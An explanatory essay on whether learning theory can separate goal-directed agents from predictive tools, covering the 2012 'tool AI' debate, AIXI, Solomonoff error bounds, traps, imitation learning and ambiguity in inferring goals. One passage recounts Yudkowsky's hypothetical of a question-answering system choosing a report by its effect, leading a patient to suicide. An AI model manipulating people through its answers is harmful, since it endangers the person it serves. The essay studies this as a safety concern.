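# Can learning theory tell agents with goals from predictive tools, and what would that do for AI safety?

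## What are a goal-directed agent, a predictive tool and a learning-theoretic account?

Researchers in AI safety often divide AI systems into goal-directed agents, which choose actions to bring about some outcome, and predictive tools, which supply a forecast or an answer for people to act on. The division matters to them because many of the worst scenarios for advanced AI involve a system that pursues an aim nobody intended, and a system with no aims would seem unable to fail in that way. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what a system can learn from data, how much data it needs, and how well it then performs. A learning-theoretic account of agency would use that mathematics to define an agent precisely enough to determine whether a particular system is one.

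A weather-forecasting program takes in pressure, temperature and satellite readings and outputs a probability of rain for tomorrow. Its developers trained it only to make those probabilities accurate, and nothing in it favours rain over sunshine. A travel-booking program receives a request to get someone to Lisbon by Thursday noon for under 400 euros. It searches for flights and reserves one, and when the airline cancels, it finds a train. Unlike the forecaster, the booking program seems to direct everything it does towards an outcome, and when circumstances change, it finds another way to reach that outcome.

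The distinction between agents and tools is not sharp. The booking program probably contains a predictor, since it has to estimate delays and prices. If its developers removed the final step, so that it displayed an itinerary but bought nothing, most people would call it a tool, even though nearly all of its computation would be unchanged.

### The 2012 exchange over "tool AI"

The contrast entered the safety debate in roughly this form, with the final step removed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent with a utility function to maximise. His counterexample was Google Maps, which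 scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can then follow the route or ignore it.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed body of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely consequences and other good options. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which he thought was possible in nearly all software of the time. A general AI in tool mode would be extremely useful and, in his view, far safer, because nothing in its instructions would give it a reason to trick anyone.

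Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, arguing that a planning tool and an agent would be much more similar internally than in their outward behavior. Both need a predictive model of the world, a way of finding good plans without checking every plan, and some representation of the user. He also thought that Karnofsky had treated the reporting step too briefly. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a search tree with billions of branches, and a planner may recommend a DNA sequence as a cancer cure for reasons that no human can verify. The designers therefore have to specify what counts as a good explanation, and the program then selects explanations by their predicted effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is certain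 and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

This example only works against designs in which the selection criterion reaches through the report to the reader's behaviour. Karnofsky's tool scores routes, not reports, and as he described it the example misses. Yudkowsky's more durable point is that "just make suggestions" is a phrase of English, and nobody can tell whether a program obeys it until someone has turned it into mathematics. (Some people also told Karnofsky that developers racing for power would build agents anyway, which bears on how much the distinction is worth and not on what it is.)

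Karnofsky's test is also outdated because it requires a programmer to find two separate steps in the code, and a trained neural network has no line that reads "execute". *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes one way to build a general agent, which is to add explicit planning to a very good predictor. The report treats it as an open question how far today's models make decisions implicitly after developers train them further on rewards. A usable definition therefore can't depend on finding readable instructions.

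### From an informal definition to a formal one

Vanessa Kosoy founded a research programme called the learning-theoretic agenda. In an interview with Will Petillo, she informally defined an agent as a system that has particular goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses those models to make long-term plans for reaching the goals. She intends the definition to cover humans and possible aliens as well as software. The weather forecaster clearly meets only the condition about models. The booking program has a goal and makes plans, but it plans only a few days ahead and its model of the world may be little more than a set of timetables, so it is an agent to a modest degree at best.

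"Agent" also has a much looser sense. The Alignment Forum's *Agent* page repeats the textbook definition, under which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A thermostat meets this definition, and so does the forecaster if putting a number on a screen counts as acting, so the definition doesn't help separate goal-directed agents from predictive tools.

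Kosoy's programme is meant to make her informal definition fully formal. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, and can be introduced with a small game from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two will be heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise.

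A *policy* is a rule that gives a system's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history of actions and observations. "Always guess one" is a policy. The *environment* is whatever returns observations in response to the policy's actions. In this example, it is the coins and the person who pays out. If the coins are fair, it returns zero heads a quarter of the time, one head half the time, and two heads a quarter of the time.

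A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones, and is the standard way to formalize a goal. In the game, it could be the total number of dollars won. Legg and Hutter study the special case where the environment sends a reward each round and utility is the sum of the rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the framework to utility functions that involve no reward signal, provided they are continuous in a technical sense. This condition excludes cases like a prize that grows with every round the agent waits before claiming it. No policy is best in that case, because any policy that claims the prize is worse than one that claims it a round later.

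A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees data. Suppose a player gives 90 per cent to both coins being fair and 10 per cent to both being biased, each landing heads nine times in ten. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* for a prior if no other policy has higher expected utility, averaged over the hypotheses with the prior as weights. The Bayes-optimal player first guesses one head, which has a 0.47 probability of winning, compared with 0.31 for two heads. If the first two tosses both show two heads, the probability that the coins are biased rises to 54 per cent and the player switches to guessing two.

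*Regret* is the utility a learner loses compared with a policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment. If the coins were biased all along, a player who knew it would guess two and win 81 cents a round on average. Guessing one wins an average of 18 cents, so the two opening rounds alone add $1.26 to the expected regret. Learning theorists typically count a learner as successful if its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

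### AIXI, the ideal agent

The prior in the coin example is arbitrary and covers only two hypotheses. A general learner needs a prior that also covers possibilities nobody listed in advance. The usual proposal starts from *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

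The *Solomonoff prior* covers all computable hypotheses and favours those with short programs. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives each hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit hypothesis gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. This is a formal version of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Doubling the position gives 10 as the next number. A certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58, but it takes longer to write down, so the prior favours 10.

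*AIXI* is the Bayes-optimal policy for the Solomonoff prior. Marcus Hutter derived it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) by combining Solomonoff's theory of prediction with the standard theory of rational choice. In the coin game, AIXI would weigh every computable rule that might connect guesses, tosses and payouts, then make the guess with the highest expected total winnings. That total includes the value of any information the guess provides for later rounds, so AIXI explores when doing so is likely to increase its total winnings and needs no separate rule for exploration.

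No computer can run AIXI, because its hypotheses include every possible program, including programs that never halt, and no general procedure can identify those. AIXI is also optimal only relative to its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses a "dogmatic" prior, which puts great weight on the hypothesis that any departure from some arbitrary policy brings zero reward forever. An agent with that prior may never depart from the policy, and so never discover that the hypothesis is false. Kosoy still takes AIXI as a starting point, and much of her agenda lists what it lacks.

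AIXI also sets the top of a scale. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a policy π as its expected performance across all computable environments μ, each with its Solomonoff weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1 so that the sum stays finite. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low, because chess is a single and rather complex environment and Deep Blue does nothing useful in any other. It scores lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

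The Deep Blue case shows why this measure cannot separate agents from tools. Deep Blue pursued checkmate as effectively as almost any program has pursued a single outcome, yet its score is close to the bottom. A resourceful machine that collected stamps and ignored the reward signal would also score badly. The environment supplies the goal by issuing rewards, and the score measures how well a policy collects them across many environments, so it cannot show whether a system has a goal of its own. Legg and Hutter designed the measure this way because they wanted to measure ability, which they argued would be unobservable without an objective to apply it to.

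### Forecasting as a kind of acting

The definitions alone do not separate the forecaster from the booking program. A forecast is an output, so it can count as a policy's action, and a utility function can score courses of events by the forecast's accuracy. For example, if the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and it rains, a common scoring rule gives a penalty of 0.09, the square of the shortfall from 1. If the forecaster's utility is defined as minus that penalty, the forecaster is formally a policy with a goal.

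Hutter worked through a simple version of this. A system has to predict a sequence of bits whose probabilities it knows. He treats each prediction as an action and gives it a credit of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The best action maximises the credit expected now plus the credit expected later. Since the bits arrive in the same way whatever the system outputs, the later credit is equal for both choices and drops out of the comparison. What remains is the instruction to name the likelier bit, which is exactly what an ordinary Bayesian predictor does. Over any number of rounds, expected credits and expected errors add up to that number, so maximising utility and minimising mistakes are the same task. (For AIXI, which does not know the probabilities, he could establish only a weaker result.)

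The same problem arises beyond forecasts. Karnofsky conceded in passing that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps, "as to any set of actions". If any set of actions fits some utility function, having one doesn't distinguish agents from tools. An account of agency therefore needs a criterion for when attributing a goal to a system does more than redescribe its actions.

Most of the formal proposals develop an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of nature to the system's present state. For a computer running a chess program, this would be possible in principle but extremely laborious, according to Lancaster University's teaching page *The Intentional Stance*. Taking the design stance means relying on what the system is for. For example, we can predict that a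 clock showing 4:45 will show five o'clock in fifteen minutes because its maker built it to keep time. Taking the intentional stance means assuming that the system has beliefs and goals and will do whatever it believes will serve those goals. We can then predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen.

Dennett thought that ascribing goals is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes him as saying that belief is objective but can be confirmed only by the success of this predictive strategy. The strategy works for the booking program, since anyone who assumes that it is trying to get the traveller to Lisbon can predict that it will book the train. The gain is harder to see for the forecaster. If we assumed that it wants to be accurate, we would expect it to be accurate, but we would expect the same from knowing how its developers trained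 it.

Within a few paragraphs, Karnofsky moved from a difference between two sets of instructions to a difference in safety. His argument involves three claims, each of which could be true even if the other two were false.

- Predicting and acting are different learning problems. This is a claim about mathematics: what a learner has to find out, how much data that takes, and what anyone can prove about the result. Hutter's bit sequence, which runs on regardless of the predictions, is one end of the range, and a game against an opponent who responds to every move is nearer the other.
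- One can classify a given system as an agent or a tool. This is a claim about particular artefacts, including systems that developers trained to predict and users then put to work on something else. A clean difference between two learning problems does not guarantee it, because a system trained on one problem may end up solving the other.
- The classification predicts danger. This is a claim about consequences, and the easy cases already pull in both directions: the booking program pursues a goal and threatens nobody, while the system in Yudkowsky's disease example does nothing but answer a question.

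## Is learning to act a different problem from learning to predict?

The claim that predicting and acting are different learning problems is the easiest of the three to settle, because mathematicians can prove theorems about learning problems. The theorems here are about how much a learner loses by starting out ignorant. For an ideal predictor, that loss has a fixed limit, which depends mainly on how complex the source of the data is. No comparable limit exists for agents, and two small examples from Kosoy show why.

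### Solomonoff's bound for prediction

Suppose that the weather follows some probabilistic law μ, which the forecaster doesn't know. Each day the forecaster announces a probability of rain. Its error for the day is the squared gap between that probability and the one μ gives, plus the squared gap for no rain. If the forecaster uses the Solomonoff prior, the expected total of these errors over the whole future is less than

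K(μ) · ln 2 + a constant

where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the result in this form. Ray Solomonoff published the first such estimate 14 years after he proposed the method, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

For a law that takes 100 bits to write down, the limit on the total is about 69, ignoring the constant. Each forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total, so on average the forecaster will be off by 0.1 or more on fewer than about 3,500 days, even if it forecasts forever.

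The proof uses the fact that the forecaster's probability for any sequence of weather is a weighted average over all its hypotheses, including μ, which has weight 2^(−K(μ)). Whatever weather occurs, the forecaster therefore gave it at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gave it, so the logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to the forecaster's is at most K(μ) bits. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum of daily contributions, each at least as large as that day's expected squared error. The expected squared errors over all days therefore add up to at most K(μ).

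The theorem assumes very little about the weather. The weather has to follow some computable probability law, but the days need not be independent and the climate need not be stable. The choice of programming language affects only the constant, and Solomonoff's method succeeds eventually even for terrible choices, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. The ideal forecaster is uncomputable, like AIXI, and the bound limits the total error without limiting the error on any particular day. The theorem also requires that the forecasts not affect the weather.

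Real predictors only approximate the ideal one. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how much of the ideal predictor's guarantee still holds for them. Let η be the extra prediction loss, in bits, of an approximate predictor on data drawn from the prior. Its total error on a particular source μ can then be on the order of K(μ) + η·2^K(μ). If K(μ) is 20 bits and η is a thousandth of a bit, the second term is about 1,000. This can happen when a predictor matches the ideal one except after a certain opening sequence, where it guesses at random for a long stretch, and that opening is very unlikely under the prior but certain under μ. Averaged over sources according to the prior, the extra error is only on the order of η. A trained network could therefore predict very well on typical data and badly on a rare kind.

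### Traps and passwords

The corresponding theorem for an agent would bound its regret by a quantity that depends on K(μ) and grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Hutter concluded in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no useful bound of this kind can depend on K(μ) alone.

Kosoy's first example is a trap. In environment 1, action A leads to a reward of −1 in every round from then on, and action B leads to +1. In environment 2, the actions are swapped. Both environments have very short programs, and an agent that knew which one it was in would collect +1 forever.

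A learner has to make its first choice with no evidence. If it picks A with probability p, its average regret per round is 2p in environment 1 and 2(1 − p) in environment 2. These add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. Over 1,000 rounds, tossing a coin gives an average total regret of 1,000 in either environment, while always choosing B gives 0 in environment 1 and 2,000 in environment 2. The first reward shows the learner which environment it is in, but by then it can no longer use the information. The Solomonoff prior covers all computable environments, including pairs like this one, so AIXI can have no general regret bound.

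Hutter responded to a similar example, which he called HeavenHell, by proposing a gentler measure that counts the decisions that were wrong given the situation the agent was already in. An agent in the trap has then made only one mistake, since none of its later actions matter. Hutter thought it unfair to blame an agent much for a decision it lacked the information to make. The measure seems right as a judgment of the agent's reasoning, but it can't replace regret for anyone who cares about what happens, because an agent stuck at −1 forever scores almost as well as one that receives +1 forever.

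Theorists often rule out traps by assuming that the agent can always get back to any state. Kosoy's password game meets this assumption, but a good bound still fails. The agent types a password of 20 binary digits into a terminal. The correct password opens a state that gives a reward of 1 per round for as long as the agent stays there, while a wrong one returns the agent to an empty prompt. Describing the game takes some fixed number of bits for the rules and about 20 more for the password. The reward is also never far away, since 20 keystrokes are enough to reach it.

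There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible passwords, and a wrong guess rules out only that password. An agent that tries them in order needs about 524,000 guesses on average and over a million in the worst case. Each extra digit adds about one bit to the description and one keystroke to the route, but doubles the number of guesses. The number of guesses therefore grows faster than any polynomial in the lengths of the description and the route.

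Now suppose that a predictor knows the rules and watches someone log in once. It gives each digit a probability of one half, which adds 0.5 to its error, so its total error for the login is 10, below the bound of about 14 for 20 bits. Each digit it sees rules out half of the remaining passwords, so after one login it can predict every later one perfectly. Hutter used the same halving to explain why his bound for predictors was so much stronger than the one he could prove for AIXI.

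This comparison is a little unfair, because an agent that had watched the login could also have used the password at once. Suppose the predictor instead watches the agent's own guesses. It still does well, because it predicts failure each time and is wrong only once, when the agent finally succeeds, which gives it a total error of about 2. The predictor can do this without knowing the password, but the agent has to find the one sequence of actions that logs it in.

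Averaging over sources removes this difficulty for Li and Teng's approximate predictors, but not for agents. If every password is equally likely, an agent still needs half a million guesses on average.

### Where the extra difficulty comes from

An agent's data depend on its actions. The forecaster finds out whether it rained regardless of what it announced. The travel-booking program learns how reliable an airline is mainly by booking with it, so its estimates become accurate for the airlines it uses and may stay wrong for the others. Hutter pointed out that an agent can therefore predict well and still act badly. Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that the agent's predictions converge for the actions it takes, but to choose well, it also needs accurate predictions for the actions it doesn't take.

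The booking program can try an unfamiliar airline, but the traveller may then miss an appointment. A predictor doesn't face this risk. Exploring does little harm when the agent can undo its mistakes, but the harm is permanent when it can't, as in the trap.

Learning to act can also require more computation than learning to predict. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) studied environments that have few underlying states but show the agent only complicated observations, such as images. The prediction problem is to learn from labelled observations how to label new ones. The exploration problem is to find policies that reach all the states, without any labels. In the simplest version of their construction, the agent can learn only by comparing two noisy observations from the same episode, which compounds the noise. If a clue from one observation is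 right 51 per cent of the time, a clue from comparing two is right 50.02 per cent of the time.

From a more elaborate version, they proved that exploration can take longer than prediction by any fixed power of the problem's size. The proof relies on a variant of a standard cryptographic assumption, that recovering a hidden pattern from very noisy data is hard. The result concerns specially built environments, and Golowich and colleagues also list cases where acting does reduce to prediction:

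- If the task lasts only one step, random actions explore it well enough.
- If someone has already collected data that cover all the states, the agent doesn't need to explore.
- If every action has a fixed result, the agent can use a predictor to build a set of action sequences that reaches every state. (The password game is of this type, but it has about a million states, and the running time grows with the number of states.)

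So learning to act is not always harder than learning to predict. The difficulty comes from having to explore over many steps and from how much there is to explore.

### Putting an imitator in control

Many developers avoid exploration by training a system to predict what an expert would do next and then letting it carry out its own predictions. This method, called behaviour cloning, turns a prediction problem into a control problem once the system starts acting, because its own actions, rather than the expert's, then determine which situations come up.

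Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors compound when an imitator acts, giving a bound on regret that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose an imitator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing wrongly at each step. If it only predicts the expert's choices, it makes an average of 0.01 mistakes over 100 steps and 0.1 over 1,000. If it acts, a mistake may take it into situations that the expert never met and its training didn't cover. If it can never recover, it spends an average of half a step off course in a 100-step task and about 48 steps in a 1,000-step task, so making the task ten times as long brings nearly a hundred times as many steps off course.

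One remedy is to let the imitator act, ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and retrain it on the answers. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced such a method, DAgger, which outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. With DAgger, total error grows linearly rather than quadratically with the length of the task if mistakes are recoverable, meaning that a single wrong action does little harm as long as the expert takes over afterwards. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that asking the expert does not help in the worst case. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, adds that such training only limits average regret, so single errors can still occur. In an environment with traps, one error may do irreversible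 harm.

Later work has weakened the case that quadratic growth is inherent in imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that regret grows only linearly if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator applies one rule throughout the task, and training penalises the imitator by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The older analysis bounds the chance of a mistake at each step, then multiplies it by the number of steps and again by the number of steps a mistake can ruin. The new analysis directly bounds the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in the task, which removes one of those two factors. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator fell no further behind the expert as the tasks got longer.

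If the expert acts partly at random, as people do when they write, errors can still grow quadratically with the length of the task. They can even grow exponentially when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, and the system under control is unstable, however easy the prediction problem is. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved this and also showed that longer demonstrations don't help. Compounding error remains a practical concern in robotics, where designers often have a robot carry out several actions each time it queries its policy. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that a common justification is that fewer queries give errors fewer chances to build up.

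I think this means that a low error rate on an expert's data does not determine how well a system will act. That also depends on how the system was trained, how much the expert's behavior varied, and whether the system can recover from its mistakes in that environment.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Solomonoff's bound requires μ to be one of the forecaster's hypotheses. Learning theorists call this condition realizability, and its absence *nonrealizability*. Real learners nearly always face nonrealizability, because they can only use hypotheses they have the computing power to work with, and the world that contains them is much larger than they are. Other agents make this worse. If Alice models Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, the simulation never ends. Even AIXI has this problem, because an environment containing a second AIXI is not computable and so is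 not among its hypotheses.

Predictors can have useful guarantees even when none of their hypotheses is true. In *prediction with expert advice*, the learner has a set of forecasting rules and doesn't assume that any of them is true. It follows their weighted advice, reducing the weight of rules that do badly, and is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best rule in the set, whatever the data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports that if a computable rule can predict some bits of an uncomputable sequence, a normalised version of Solomonoff's method learns to predict those bits.

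The panel method works because the learner can score every rule on the same data, including the rules it didn't follow, which an agent usually can't do. If one adviser recommends taking a job in Lisbon and another recommends staying at home, the agent sees only the result of the choice it makes, and by then it may be unable to try the other. Hutter suspected that nobody could extend prediction with expert advice to active agents in general.

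Theorists have made some progress since. In some results, the bound on regret grows in proportion to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them and aims for a guarantee that holds even for the worst member of the set. But the theory of learning to act is much less complete than the theory of prediction, and AISI still lists as an open question how to get guarantees for agents that could run on the hardware of today's largest models.

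### From problems to systems

Learning theory therefore supports the claim that predicting and acting are different problems, at least when acting involves exploration or mistakes that can't be undone. This doesn't give us a way to classify systems, because the same network can be used for either problem. If a network predicts how human drivers steer, the problem is prediction while its output goes to a screen, but it becomes control once engineers connect the network to the steering wheel, even though the weights stay the same.

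Whether a network was trained to act or to predict also doesn't settle what it has learned. A good predictor of human drivers may have to represent where they are trying to go, and there is a theorem that sufficiently competent agents contain a model of their world, which could be used for prediction. To decide whether a particular system has a goal, we need a test of its behaviour or internal workings.

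## Why can some goal be fitted to every system?

An obvious test is whether the system's behaviour maximises some utility function. As Karnofsky conceded, though, one can fit a utility function to any set of actions. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe that works for any policy. For every history h and every action a, set

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

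A system that follows the policy receives a reward of 1 at every step, the maximum possible. The function that assigns these rewards is a *contrived utility function*, meaning one that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does anyway.

Suppose a rock on a hillside could stay put, roll left or roll right each second. A function contrived to fit the rock gives it 1 point for each second at rest. The rock stays put, so it scores 3,600 points an hour, the most any policy can score.

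A lookup table lists one output for every possible input, like a phrasebook that pairs English sentences with Portuguese ones. The function contrived to represent its goal gives a score of 1 whenever the output matches the table's entry. If the phrasebook translates "Where is the station?" as the Portuguese for "Where is the airport?", that output also scores 1, so by this standard the phrasebook contains no errors.

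For a chess program, the function gives 1 point for each move the program would choose. Under this rule alone, a program that could give checkmate on move 20 would score more by playing on. This can be fixed by giving no points after the first departure from the program's policy. Giving checkmate then brings the total to 20, while declining leaves it at 19. The program is now a perfect optimiser of its function, and the same method works for a program that gives away its queen in every game.

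Most chess programs sometimes lose, so they maximise "win the game" only imperfectly. A contrived function that rewards exactly the moves a program makes fits its play perfectly, so if we chose the goal with the best fit, we would choose that function over the goal the programmers had in mind. But nobody can write down the contrived function without already knowing what the program will do in every position, so it doesn't help predict the next move.

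### What coherence theorems leave out

Some arguments about AI risk gave utility functions a larger role. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out the argument that we should expect very capable AI systems to behave as if they maximised expected utility. The argument rests on the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose a traveller prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the plane and the plane to the train, and will pay a euro to swap any ticket for one she prefers. Starting with a train ticket, she swaps it for a plane ticket, then a bus ticket, then a train ticket, and ends up with the ticket she started with and three euros less. A capable system would presumably avoid such losses.

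*Coherence theorems* make this more precise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known one, which is about an agent that chooses between gambles. If its preferences are complete and consistent in certain ways, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

Shah accepts the theorem but denies that it implies a system is goal-directed. The theorem applies to preferences over outcomes, and an outcome can be an entire history of the world. If the traveller ranks the history in which she makes three swaps above every other, she has paid three euros for what she wanted. Shah also describes a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise a contrived utility function and nobody can exploit either of them, but neither seems to want anything. Such a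 system could even be intelligent in some sense, if it contained an accurate model of the world that had no effect on its actions.

This conclusion is fairly narrow, since Shah leaves open whether people will build goal-directed systems for other reasons. He also expects a system that maximises an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be relatively simple. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the arguments still imply a pressure on systems to consistently make certain favoured outcomes more likely. That seems plausible for a system that already favours some outcomes and pursues them clumsily. It is harder to see which outcomes the twitching robot would be pushed towards.

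The theorems also have more content if we limit what the utility function can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) covers a setting without chance in which only the final state has value. Suppose a lift can reach any floor in one step but always stays where it is. If it starts on the first floor, it stays there when it could have gone to the second, so the first floor must be worth at least as much as the second. If it starts on the second floor, the same reasoning shows that the second must be worth at least as much as the first. All floors must therefore have equal value, so the only utility function that fits the lift is one that makes every policy equally good. If the function can also assign value to what happens along the way, every policy again fits some non-trivial function. Shah's point still holds, because someone has to justify the restriction.

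### The planner and the reward

Shah's examples are systems without goals, but a different difficulty arises with people, who have goals and often pursue them badly. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a set of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that the person acts optimally apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what can be inferred without that assumption.

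Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and lapses. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. To isolate the problem, they suppose that the observer already knows the entire policy, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

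Suppose a man can smoke or abstain each evening, and he always smokes. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | Predicted action | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Smoke | Buy him cigarettes |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Smoke | Hide his cigarettes |
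| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Smoke | Nothing in particular |

The anti-rational pair reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out. The same is true for any planner p and reward R. If −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward, then −p with −R produces the same policy as p with R.

The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so it fits the man's behaviour with any reward function. This is enough to prove Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy.

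Offering the smoker money to abstain would not show which planner describes him. Suppose someone offers him five euros and he accepts. If a euro is worth as much to him as a cigarette, the rational planner compares 5 with 1 and abstains. The anti-rational planner compares −5 with −1, takes the lower number and also abstains. The indifferent planner can produce the same behaviour, though it needs a longer rule, "smoke unless someone pays".

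A helper who can't choose between the pairs may do a lot of damage. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the wrong choice can leave the man with 2 less than the right one would. Tossing a coin guarantees an expected loss of no more than 1, and no strategy guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result: whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

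The indifferent planner matters most for telling agents from tools. It describes a device that follows a rule and has no goal, but it fits the behaviour of every system, including systems that have goals.

### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest pair, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, does not solve this problem. It seems like it should, because an indifferent planner has to contain a rule for every situation, which looks much more complicated than a goal plus some competence at pursuing it.

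Suppose the shortest program for the man's policy, covering every situation he could face, is a million bits long. A program can also produce the policy from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the reward. If the instruction to apply the planner takes 100 bits, no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits. We can also turn the program for the policy into an indifferent pair by adding "return this policy whatever the reward" and a reward of zero everywhere. If that adds 100 bits, the indifferent pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long, which is within 200 bits of the shortest pair that fits.

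The same reasoning applies to a planner that looks only one step ahead, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, which is the contrived utility function again. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward also adds little length, so the man's true reward function and its opposite belong to pairs of nearly the same length.

All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these operations have short programs. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the one-character name "0", but they would have to know the correct pair first.

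A difference of 200 bits is huge under the Solomonoff prior, so a near-tie doesn't show that simplicity selects the wrong pair. To show that, Armstrong and Mindermann need their conjecture that any pair that matches human judgments about rationality is substantially longer than the shortest one. Their example is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how much of each price was bias and how much was preference, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. Separating preferences from mistakes therefore seems to take information that the policy doesn't contain.

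That argument is persuasive when applied to people but less so for a chess program. The shortest program for its policy may well consist of a search procedure and a definition of checkmate, so the natural pair of planner and reward would also be close to the minimum complexity. Even then, simplicity doesn't clearly favour that pair, because a planner that ignores the reward can contain the same short program and be paired with a reward of zero.

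Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about rewards and planners that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. They point out that people constantly attribute goals and mistakes to each other and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

### What optimal behaviour leaves open

Even if we assume that a system is perfectly rational, which excludes the anti-rational and indifferent planners, its behaviour doesn't reveal a unique reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much remains undetermined. They assume unlimited data and a known environment with finitely many states, so the ambiguity doesn't come from a lack of observations.

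Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes nothing about which policy is best. A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that reduces the value of rewards at each later step. Suppose a journey runs from home through Madrid to Lisbon, with γ = 0.9, Φ = 10 in Madrid and Φ = 0 elsewhere. The first leg gains 0.9 × 10 = 9. The second loses 10, which is worth 9 from the traveller's starting point because it comes a step later. The new reward function appears to include a fondness for Madrid, but the total for the journey is the same, and so is the best route.

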